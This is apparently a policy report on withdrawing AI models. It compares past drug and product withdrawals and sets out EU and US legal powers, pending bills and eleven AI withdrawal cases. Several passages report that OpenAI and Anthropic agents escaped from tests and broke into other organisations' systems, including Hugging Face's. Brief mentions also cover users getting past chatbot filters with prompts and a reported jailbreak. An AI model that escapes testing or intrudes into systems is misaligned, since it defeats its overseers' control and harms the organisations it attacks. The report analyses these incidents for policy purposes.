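The restrictions on Grok, like most AI withdrawals, are too recent for researchers to have followed users for long, but older removals of popular products have a longer record. In 2010 the maker of OxyContin, an American painkiller, made the pills harder to misuse, and many people who had misused them turned to heroin. Britain phased out another painkiller, co-proxamol, from 2005, and deaths from it fell sharply. In 1977 the US government tried to ban the sweetener saccharin but gave up under public pressure. In January 2025 the video app TikTok went offline in the United States for less than a day.

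| | Danger of the main substitute | Notice | Evasion | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OxyContin, 2010 | Heroin was deadlier | None to the public | Possible but laborious | The manufacturer, with the drug regulator's approval |
| Co-proxamol, 2005–07 | Other common painkillers were less deadly in overdose | Three years | Limited to leftover tablets, special prescriptions and perhaps the internet | The medicines regulator |
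| Saccharin, 1977 | Sugar carried different risks, especially for diabetics | Months, but the ban never took effect | Never tested | Congress |
| TikTok, 2025 | RedNote raised at least the same worries about China | About nine months | Difficult during the shutdown | Congress by law, the president in practice |

### OxyContin and the move to heroin

OxyContin contains oxycodone, an opioid like morphine and heroin. Each pill released a large dose over 12 hours, but anyone who crushed it got the whole dose at once. On 5 August 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, stopped shipping this version without telling the public, and four days later it began shipping one that was hard to crush, according to *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018). The new pill was an equivalent replacement for patients who swallowed the drug as prescribed, but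 not for people who crushed it. The closest AI parallel is therefore the removal of a single function, such as Replika's erotic role-play, rather than the retirement of a model.

The new pill reduced misuse. In a national survey, the share of people who said they had misused OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. Some people found ways to defeat the new design, and others swallowed more pills.

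Purdue made the change everywhere at once, so researchers had no unaffected state to use for comparison. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, relied instead on differences in earlier misuse. Between 2004 and 2009, the share of people who had misused OxyContin in the past year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new pill drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where misuse had been most common. The basic model for each state and year was:

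heroin death rate = state's usual level + national change that year + (δ for that year × state's earlier misuse rate)

Here δ measures how much more the death rate had changed since 2009 for each extra percentage point of earlier misuse. It was close to zero in every year before the new pill was introduced, then rose sharply and kept growing until the data ended in 2013.

By then, each extra percentage point of earlier OxyContin misuse was associated with 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people and a 0.8-point larger drop in misuse. That works out to about 3.1 extra heroin deaths per 100,000 for each one-point drop in misuse. A full point is a very large change, since only about 0.6% of people nationally had misused OxyContin in a given year.

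Alpert and colleagues also estimate that the new pill caused up to 80% of the growth in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. The heroin death rate doubled over those years, and they calculate that it would have risen by 21% without the new pill. This is their least secure figure, because it depends on predicting the outcome in a state with no OxyContin misuse, and no such state existed. The evidence that some people switched to heroin is much stronger. OxyContin misuse predicted the rise in heroin deaths, but painkiller misuse in general did not. The result also changed little when they left out Florida, which was closing clinics that had sold opioids freely.

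Evans and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the timing. They tested every month from the start of 2009 to the end of 2011 as a possible turning point and chose the one where the trend changed most clearly. That month was August 2010 for oxycodone prescriptions and September 2010 for heroin deaths. None of the seven other opioids they checked dropped significantly at that time, as some probably would have if doctors had become more cautious about opioids in general.

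They then grouped states by how much oxycodone they had received and by their earlier heroin death rate, a rough guide to how easily people could buy heroin. In states where both had been high, combined deaths from heroin and other opioids grew at least as fast after the change as before. In states where oxycodone had been common but heroin scarce, they grew more slowly. The new pill therefore probably saved lives in some states but not in others.

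Evans and colleagues claim in their abstract that a heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new pill prevented. But they found only that the combined national total did not clearly change, so deaths could also have risen or fallen modestly. Alpert and colleagues' estimates for all overdoses were similarly imprecise.

Evans and colleagues put the yearly risk of a fatal overdose at about 0.5% for heroin users and 0.15% for people who misused painkillers. On those figures, deaths would rise if more than 30% of the people who gave up the pills moved to heroin, even if everyone else stopped taking drugs. In a survey of people in treatment for OxyContin misuse, about a third had switched to other drugs, 70% of them to heroin. So about 23% of those surveyed had moved to heroin, which is not far below 30%, though people in treatment were probably not typical.

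The longer-term results look worse. *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2020) extends the comparison between states to 2017. From 2013, deaths from synthetic opioids, mainly illegally made fentanyl, rose most in states where OxyContin misuse had been common. Powell and Pacula think the larger demand for heroin encouraged dealers to stretch their supply with fentanyl, which is cheap and far stronger, and that fentanyl then spread into cocaine. They estimate that the new pill raised the national overdose rate by 14% in 2013 and more than doubled it by 2017.

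The 2017 figure is an extrapolation, as Powell and Pacula acknowledge, and other differences between the states had seven years to develop. But it shows how misleading a short follow-up can be, since the change still looked roughly neutral in 2013. Powell and Pacula also found no sign that fewer new users were becoming dependent, as people could reasonably have hoped at that point. First-time admissions for heroin treatment rose more in the states where OxyContin misuse had been highest.

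### Co-proxamol and the fall in poisoning deaths

Co-proxamol combined paracetamol with a weak opioid, and a fatal dose was not much larger than a normal one. Between 1997 and 1999 it was involved in 766 suicides in England and Wales, about a fifth of all suicides by drug poisoning. In January 2005 the government's advisers on drug safety announced that it would leave the market by the end of 2007. Until then, doctors were not to start new patients on it and were to move existing patients to other painkillers where they could.

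*Six-Year Follow-Up of Impact of Co-proxamol Withdrawal in England and Wales* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2012) used trends from 1998 to 2004 to estimate what would have happened without the withdrawal announcement. The table compares those estimates with the actual figures, as quarterly averages for 2005 to 2010. Suicides include deaths for which the coroner could not establish intent.

| | Expected | With the withdrawal | Difference (95% interval) |
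|---|---|---|---|
| Co-proxamol prescriptions | 1,018,000 | 482,000 | −536,000 (−941,000 to −130,000) |
| Prescriptions for six other painkillers | 9,436,000 | 10,889,000 | +1,453,000 (+1,200,000 to +1,706,000) |
| Suicides with co-proxamol | 34 | 13 | −21 (−34 to −8) |
| Suicides with other painkillers | 38 | 42 | +4 (−8 to +16) |
| All suicides | 1,129 | 1,140 | +11 (−81 to +104) |

Suicides with co-proxamol fell by 61%, or about 500 deaths over the six years. Doctors prescribed more of the alternatives, but suicides with those drugs did not rise significantly. The confidence interval for other painkillers includes a rise large enough to cancel most of the reduction, but the yearly counts make that unlikely. Suicides with other painkillers rose from 168 in 2004 to 200 in 2006, then fell to about 150 a year from 2007. Over the same period, suicides with co-proxamol fell from 189 a year to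 8 in 2010.

The total number of suicides did not fall. Hawton and colleagues suggest that the recession that began in 2008 may have hidden the benefit. The total also varies too much to show whether there was a benefit, since its interval spans nearly 200 deaths a quarter and the expected reduction was 21. The researchers could not test whether some people had turned to methods other than poisoning, but they thought a large shift was unlikely because people often prefer a particular method.

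Ireland withdrew the same drug, co-proxamol, abruptly in January 2006. *Use of analgesics in intentional drug overdose presentations to hospital* (Corcoran, Reulbach and colleagues, 2010) found that hospital cases of deliberate overdose involving the drug were 84% lower over the next three years than over the previous three. The paper describes this as a larger effect than in Britain, where the withdrawal was gradual. The comparison is loose because the British figures count deaths, but it suggests that giving notice can do harm when the product is dangerous. England and Wales recorded 250 co-proxamol suicides during the three-year phase-out.

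Advance notice mattered to patients, some of whom had taken co-proxamol for years. People with arthritis and other long-term pain objected that nothing else worked as well for them, and members of Parliament took up their case. The regulator doubted that the drug was particularly effective, but an average trial result cannot predict which drug will work for a particular patient. After 2007, doctors could still prescribe co-proxamol as an unlicensed drug, on their own responsibility. Hawton and colleagues did not measure pain, so their study is good evidence of fewer poisonings but cannot show how much the withdrawal harmed patients who preferred the drug.

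Co-proxamol probably had a better outcome than OxyContin because people used the two drugs for different reasons. Someone dependent on opioids needs another dose within hours and will look for one. Most co-proxamol users wanted pain relief, which safer drugs could usually provide. A person in a suicidal crisis who found a less dangerous drug at home was more likely to survive.

### Saccharin and the ban that Congress stopped

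The US government banned cyclamate, a popular artificial sweetener, in 1969 after a study linked it to bladder tumours in rats. Makers of diet drinks switched to saccharin. In March 1977 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it would ban saccharin too, because Canadian researchers had found bladder tumours in rats that ate very large amounts of it. The FDA had little choice, because a 1958 law known as the Delaney clause prohibited any food additive that caused cancer in animals at any dose.

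The public reacted much more strongly than it had to the cyclamate ban. By 1977 saccharin was the only artificial sweetener on the American market, since the FDA did not finally clear aspartame until 1981. Diabetics and dieters wrote to Congress in large numbers, and an industry group, the Calorie Control Council, paid for newspaper advertisements that ridiculed the size of the doses given to the rats. The companies had an interest in keeping saccharin on sale, but their campaign does not explain why so many customers joined in. Without saccharin, diabetics who wanted something sweet would have had only sugar.

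In November 1977 Congress passed the Saccharin Study and Labeling Act, which blocked the FDA's proposed ban on saccharin for 18 months, ordered more research and required a cancer warning on products containing it. Congress repeatedly extended the moratorium. Later research traced the tumours seen in rats to a reaction in their urine that does not occur in people, and studies of human users found no clear increase in bladder cancer. The FDA dropped its proposal in 1991. In 2000 the government removed saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens, and Congress ended the warning label requirement.

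The protesters turned out to be right about saccharin, but they couldn't have known it in 1977. They objected because they had no good replacement, and they would have had the same reason to object if saccharin had been dangerous, so public anger is poor evidence about a product's safety. The moratorium on the ban was still a sensible response to weak evidence of a small risk, because it kept saccharin available with a warning while researchers investigated. The same delay would have been much harder to defend for a product that could cause sudden, widespread harm.

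### TikTok's brief shutdown

In April 2024 Congress gave ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, until 19 January 2025 to sell the app's American business. Lawmakers feared that the Chinese government could obtain Americans' data or influence what they watched. If ByteDance did not sell, app stores and hosting companies would face heavy fines for carrying TikTok, but users would not be fined. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025.

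TikTok cut off its American users late on January 18, 2025. An on-screen message said that President-elect Donald Trump had indicated he would work on a solution. Service began to return about 14 hours later, after Trump promised to delay enforcement of the ban. The outgoing administration had already said it would leave enforcement to him, so TikTok probably did not have to shut down when it did. The shutdown put pressure on politicians just as the company needed their help.

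Many users had already moved to RedNote, the English name for the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. Reuters reported that more than 700,000 people joined in two days. Some users said they chose it as a protest. If the danger was that a company under Chinese law held Americans' data, moving to RedNote did not remove it. RedNote was built mainly for people in China and had none of the arrangements for storing American data in the United States that TikTok had made during years of negotiation. The episode shows how quickly people can find a substitute, but interest in RedNote faded once TikTok returned, so it is unclear whether they would have stayed.

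On his first day in office, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He then extended the delay several times, in effect suspending Congress's deadline for a year. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their stores until 13 February because they wanted assurance that they would not be fined. In January 2026 ByteDance completed a deal that transferred most of the American business to a joint venture led by American and other non-Chinese investors, and kept just under 20%. The threat of withdrawal helped to change TikTok's ownership, although users had lost the app for less than a day.

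### Where the comparison with AI fails

Old OxyContin pills ran out after Purdue stopped making them. Their share of OxyContin prescriptions fell from 7.4% in January 2011 to 0.6% that December, according to figures cited by Alpert and colleagues. Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained available after Runway deleted it, because anyone with a copy of a published model can make more at almost no cost. A hosted model is easier to withdraw than a drug, since customers have no leftover supply. Anthropic ended all use of Fable 5 in an evening, while people were still dying from co-proxamol three years after its licence ended. The co-proxamol figures therefore understate how well withdrawal would work for hosted models and greatly overstate it for open-weight ones.

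AI models and their substitutes also change much faster than drugs or food additives. Co-proxamol was the same drug in 2004 as in 1998, so Hawton and colleagues could use seven years of data as a baseline. GPT-5.1, one of GPT-4o's intended successors, outlasted it in ChatGPT by less than a month. A study comparing the year before a model's withdrawal with the year after might cover several different models in each period. Rapid change can improve the outcome of a withdrawal, because a developer can improve a disappointing successor within weeks, but it can also worsen the outcome, because a rival can release a model with the same dangerous abilities. The saccharin dispute took 23 years to resolve, and any AI model would be obsolete after that long.

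Removing an AI model may break other companies' software, whereas withdrawing a painkiller doesn't stop other medicines from working. Saccharin is the closest of the four cases, because it was an ingredient in other companies' products. But a drinks company knew its recipe and could reformulate before a ban took effect, whereas most of the model changes in Kim's study came after the shutdown. People who use a program may not know which model it contains, and its developer usually chooses the substitute for all of them, so their preferences may have little influence on which model they use next.

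The drug studies relied on official records of deaths and the substances involved. Nobody keeps comparable records of harm involving chatbots. To repeat Alpert and colleagues' comparison for GPT-4o, researchers would need to know how common harmful use was in different places before the withdrawal, and OpenAI has not published that information.

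## Who has the legal power to order a withdrawal

European Union law allows officials to take a general-purpose AI model off the market, but they do not appear to have used that power as of early December 2026. The United States has no such law, but its government took Fable 5 offline in an evening under export rules meant to keep American technology from foreign military intelligence services. Congress is now considering bills that would explicitly give the government power to order a withdrawal. Developers can already withdraw their own models under their contracts with users.

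### The European Commission and Article 93

Under the EU's AI Act, national authorities supervise most AI products, while the Commission and its AI Office supervise general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Claude. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, that article lets the Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to meet its basic duties under the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In EU product law, withdrawing a product means stopping further supply, and recalling it means taking it back from people who already have it or disabling it. The developer of a hosted model can do both by shutting off access, but nobody could realistically recall published weights.

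Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk only after evaluating the model and finding serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk to the Union. The article sets no such condition for withdrawal, the harshest measure, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". In practice, the test is probably stricter. A recital to the Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), presents withdrawal as a way of enforcing developers' duties, so the Commission would be wise to identify a breach. EU measures must also be proportionate, and a judge would want to know why a milder one was not enough.

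Before ordering a withdrawal, the European Commission would usually ask for documents and test the model. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure and has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the regulation, officials can demand the same access as the developer's own staff, including to the weights, and can make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the officials tested. The AI Office may then open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Anthropic made a similar bargain with the US government in June, but no statute set out a procedure for it.

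The regulation also allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, based on initial evidence, that the developer has broken the Act. A developer could dispute this power in court, because Article 93 doesn't mention interim measures and the Commission introduced them in a procedural regulation.

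Under Article 94, model developers have the same procedural rights as companies that sell other products in the EU. Officials must give their exact grounds and allow the company at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent. The company can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but it normally has to comply in the meantime unless a judge suspends it.

A developer that ignores a request under Article 93 risks a fine. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings, but this rule does not delay a withdrawal.

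The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 for models released on or after 2 August 2025. For older models, they begin in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. GPT-5 came out five days after the cut-off, so the Commission can already act against it. The Commission could not yet have used these powers against GPT-4o, the model whose users fought hardest to keep it.

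So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In October it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January.

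That case may also test which models the Act covers. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models on the market, not those still in testing. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official accepts that the rules do not apply during tests, but says they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Even if the official is right, withdrawal would be an odd remedy for a model that nobody outside the company can use.

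Data-protection authorities have moved faster. Italy's Garante blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 within two weeks of a data breach, under a law not written for AI models. But that power depends on how a company handles personal data, so it would be little use against a model dangerous for other reasons.

### How a US export-control letter works

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually controls exports through published lists of goods, software and technology. It can also send a single company what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a particular export now needs a licence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation would involve. BIS had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to S&P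 Global, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told Congress that the letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export licence applications.

The June letter to Anthropic cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which applies only when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will help the military intelligence services of certain countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few heavily sanctioned states such as Iran. Officials review licence applications with a presumption of denial, so refusal is likely.

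Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

Neither provision fits a worldwide ban well. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country, including US allies. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented, though it accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. Section 4817 is meant for technology that several departments have identified together after public comment. Kessler says other departments had not formally reviewed the order.

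### Whether using a model is an export

The June order applied to foreigners inside the United States through the deemed-export rule, which covers any release of controlled technology to them. The rule does not treat US permanent residents as foreigners. A company that shows a restricted chip design to a Chinese engineer in Texas may need the same licence as if it had sent the design to China. But Fable 5 users receive only the model's answers, so it is unclear whether Anthropic has released any technology to them.

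Rozenshtein considers three things that Commerce might be controlling:

- **The weights.** These fit the definition of technology best, but they never leave the developer's servers. Controlling them would affect foreign employees and not ordinary customers.
- **Dangerous answers.** The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so code for a cyberattack might count. That does not obviously justify blocking a foreigner who wants help with an essay.
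- **Access to the running model.** This is what the order cut off, and it has the weakest legal basis.

Commerce's past statements weaken its case that remote access to a model is an export. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS treated remote use of cloud software as not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both see the bill as a sign that current law does not already cover it. The bill is modest evidence of this, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power that already exists.

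Commerce's best reply may be that access to a model gives away some of its technology through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. This argument holds if enough answers can transfer the model's abilities. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares distillation to working from object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can partly reconstruct the source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover it. The comparison is weaker if distillation is much easier than reconstructing source code, and Anthropic has warned that Chinese developers use distillation to copy its models' abilities. Still, Commerce would be asking a court to accept a reading of the rule that the bureau had avoided for years.

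### Appeals, penalties and the limits of the letter

Companies normally challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges overturn arbitrary decisions. The 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from that review (govinfo). A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or clearly went beyond the statute, but these claims are harder to win.

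On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Its complaint, quoted by War on the Rocks, argued that the order exceeded "every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest". It also argued that emergency economic powers, which the letter had not cited, could not justify the order, because Congress has barred the president from using them to restrict "informational materials". Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that Legion dropped the case after access returned. The court therefore did not rule on whether the order was lawful, and Commerce could use the same reasoning again.

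Few companies would risk ignoring a letter while they waited for a court. Under the penalties section in govinfo's *Title 50*, a wilful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Commerce can also impose civil fines of $300,000, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. These penalties apply to each violation, so they could add up quickly for a service with millions of foreign users. Commerce must hold a hearing before it imposes a civil penalty, but it can issue the letter without one.

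An export letter cannot stop Americans from using a model in the United States. They lost Fable 5 because Anthropic could not distinguish them from foreign nationals, so a developer that had already verified every customer's nationality could have kept serving Americans. The regulations also exempt software that is already widely available to the public, which would probably protect most open-weight models after publication. The *Harvard Law Review* essay suggests that Fable 5 might qualify too, but that seems doubtful because Anthropic had let the public use the model without ever giving anyone a copy.

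### The voluntary executive order

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gives the government no power to withdraw a model. It only invites developers to join a framework for giving officials early access to new models, and developers can decline without breaking any rule. MeriTalk reports that the order explicitly rules out using the framework to require a licence, clearance or permit for a new model.

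Ten days after Trump signed that order, his administration used a different law to impose a licence requirement on two models. The disclaimer applied only to the new framework, so the requirement did not strictly contradict it. But the requirement made the disclaimer less reassuring to developers, who could stay out of the voluntary scheme and still receive an export letter.

### State laws, consumer regulators and courts

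State laws on frontier AI, the most capable models, mainly require disclosure. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not give state officials the power to shut a model down. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. In 2024, California's legislature passed a tougher bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully, but the governor vetoed it.

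Consumer-protection law may be more useful. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives consumers or treats them unfairly. To show unfairness, it must prove that a product causes or is likely to cause substantial harm, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the harm, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. The FTC can ask a federal court for an urgent injunction or reach a settlement with the company. In a 2021 settlement, the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete facial-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. In a 2023 settlement, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance.

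These precedents involved specialised systems that few consumers had chosen. With a popular chatbot, the FTC would have to weigh the harm against the benefits to everyone else. An order to add safeguards or keep children out would be easier to defend than a complete shutdown.

In private lawsuits, too, restrictions are easier to obtain than a withdrawal. Before a judge issues a permanent injunction, the plaintiff generally has to show harm that money cannot repair, and the judge considers the hardship to both sides and the public interest. Under this test, the families suing OpenAI could ask for age checks or a block on certain advice, as some have, but they would find it much harder to get a model withdrawn when millions of other people use it. Copyright law offers a more direct route to withdrawal, because it allows judges to order the destruction of infringing copies. The New York Times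 asked for this in 2023, when it sued OpenAI over models trained on its articles.

### Bills before Congress

None of the proposals below had become law by early December 2026. They differ in whether officials could stop a release, withdraw a model already in use, or both.

| Proposal | Who could act, and when | Stop a release | Withdraw a model in use | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
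| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Homeland Security, after certain catastrophic incidents | No | Yes | House Homeland Security Committee, late November |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Commerce Secretary, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Under revision, with no new text |
| Senate draft | Government, if it judges a model unsafe | Yes | Not specified | No text published by mid-September |
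| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency (NSA), through a review before release | Yes, for a limited time | Only when the developer substantially changes the model | Two House committees, mid-November |

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop their systems and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. After consulting the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies, Homeland Security could order the company to slow the system down or switch it off. Fines would be up to $2 million a day for breaking the basic rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’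 under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a part of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules.

The bill would cover few systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the computing used to train the system must have cost more than $100 million. A company that offers the system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If "system" means a single model, the bill would not cover a new release until it had a year of large sales, and Fable 5 would have been exempt in June. If it means a whole service, such as Claude, the bill would cover new models from their first day. It might never cover an open-weight model that its developer gives away.

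Broadband Breakfast also points out that the bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. An incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing, and OpenAI's agents had started inside a test, partly using an unreleased model.

The FRONTIER Act would go further. The version described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or even internal use. That power would cover unreleased models like the one in the Hugging Face attack.

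The bill's future depends on a dispute about state law. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan wrote it to stop states from adding certain duties. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may continue without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes.

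The Senate draft would require leading developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block a release. Companies could challenge a block in federal court, a clearer right of appeal than Anthropic had in June. However, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relied on a Reuters report from unnamed sources, and the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

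Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. The bill would give the NSA 30 days to examine a new model for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers, and the agency could take another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline. The review would also apply to substantial changes to existing models, so the NSA could delay an update, even a safer one, while the old version stayed on sale.

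Based on these descriptions, a jailbreak like the one Amazon reported would probably not have triggered a shutdown under the AI Kill Switch Act, because it had not led to a catastrophic incident. The FRONTIER Act would have required Commerce to find that a catastrophe was imminent, a finding Anthropic would have disputed. Both bills would require stronger grounds for a shutdown than the export letter did. Unless Congress also limited export letters, officials could keep using them when they could not meet the bills' requirements.

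This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will lapse. Lieu wants a vote before that date. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and he will join the House leadership, so his proposal is more likely than most to be reintroduced. It would still need the signature of a president who has so far preferred voluntary arrangements, or enough votes to override his veto.

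### What developers' contracts allow

A developer can withdraw a model without proving that it is dangerous. OpenAI's terms for individual users have for years allowed the company to discontinue its services if it gives notice and refunds any unused prepaid amount. Retiring one model is a smaller step, since a ChatGPT subscriber pays for a changing service rather than a lasting right to GPT-4o. The terms have also limited most claims to what the customer paid over the previous year or $100, whichever is greater, and required many American users to resolve disputes through arbitration instead of in court.

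Promises made outside the contract give users a slightly stronger basis for a legal claim. If a company advertises a feature and removes it soon after people subscribe, they may have a claim for misleading advertising. Replika's subscribers had better evidence for such a claim than GPT-4o's users because they had collected adverts for erotic role-play. Sam Altman had promised GPT-4o's users "plenty of notice" without specifying a number of days, and a court would struggle to treat that as a precise commitment. Even a successful claim would more likely bring a refund than the model's return.

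EU consumers have a somewhat stronger position under a 2019 directive on digital content. A company needs a valid reason in its contract to change a digital service beyond routine maintenance. If the change leaves a customer with a more than slightly worse service, they can cancel without charge within 30 days, unless the company lets them keep the unchanged version at no extra cost. This right helps customers who have paid for a year in advance but does little for monthly subscribers, who could cancel anyway. The directive does not require the company to keep the old model running.

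Business customers can negotiate longer notice or guaranteed access, and software developers can rely to some extent on published retirement schedules. But contracts commonly excuse a company from providing a service when the law forbids it. Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), and it sued the government instead of Anthropic. The contract may have helped Legion show that the order harmed it, but would not have entitled Legion to a model that Anthropic could not lawfully supply.

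## What decides whether a withdrawal reduces harm

A developer or government can be entitled to withdraw a model and still leave people worse off, because the effect depends largely on what users do next. Co-proxamol's withdrawal reduced poisoning deaths because most patients could use safer painkillers. But some people turned to heroin when they could no longer crush OxyContin. The effects of withdrawing AI models probably vary as much, though there is less evidence about them.

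### The AI cases side by side

The table compares eleven AI withdrawals and restrictions.

| Case | Who decided | Stated reason | Notice | Best substitute | Main evasion route | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI | Simpler menu | None | GPT-5 | None needed; API open | Two to five days | Restored to paying users |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | OpenAI | Low use, better successors | 15 days | GPT-5.2 | None needed; API open | Permanent | Held |
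| Replika role-play, 2023 | Luka | Safety and ethical standards | None | Other companion apps | Prompts that got past the filter | Seven weeks | Restored to older accounts |
| Character.AI chat for minors, 2025 | Character.AI | Minors' safety | About four weeks | The company's video and story tools | Passing as an adult | No end date | Effect on teenagers unknown |
| Custom agents in China, 2026 | Alibaba and ByteDance, under new state rules | Rules on emotional dependence | None at Alibaba; three months to move at ByteDance | ByteDance's Maoxiang app | None reported | Permanent | Held despite protests |
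| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | US government, then Anthropic | National security | Hours | Opus 4.8 | None practical | Under three weeks | Returned with stricter safeguards |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Garante | Data protection, children | One day | Bing's chatbot | VPN | Four weeks | Returned after changes |
| DeepSeek app in South Korea, 2025 | DeepSeek, after the regulator objected | Handling of personal data | None reported; existing users kept access | DeepSeek's website | None needed | Ten weeks | Downloads resumed after changes |
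| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2024 | Runway | None given | None | Mirror copies of the same model | None needed | Permanent at the original address | Model stayed available |
| Grok's undressing function, 2026 | X and xAI, under government pressure | Illegal images of real people | None | Undressing websites | Grok's own app, where filters sometimes failed | No end date | Overall effect unmeasured |
| EU ban on undressing software, 2026 | EU | Sexual images made without consent | More than six months | Image tools with safeguards | Websites that ignored the ban | Permanent | Nine of ten leading sites still open on the first day |

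Access was restored in five of the eleven cases, each time within about ten weeks. OpenAI and Luka restored it under pressure from customers. In the ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Fable 5 cases, access returned after the company changed something that officials had objected to.

Restrictions were easiest to evade when the product stayed available to other people. Italians could pretend to be abroad and teenagers could claim to be adults, but nobody could log in to Fable 5 after Anthropic switched it off for everyone. Restricting only some users spares people who had no part in the problem, but it also leaves the restricted users a way to regain access.

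Nobody has reliably measured harm before and after any of these measures, so the last column mostly records whether each measure lasted rather than whether fewer people were hurt.

### A simple accounting of harm

Suppose that after a withdrawal, a share *a* of users move to a lawful substitute, a share *e* evade the measure and a share *q* quit, so that a + e + q = 1. The average harm in these groups is then *hs*, *he* and *hq*. The transition itself costs each user *c* on average, and *h0* is the average harm with the old model. The withdrawal reduces harm only if:

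a·hs + e·he + q·hq + c < h0

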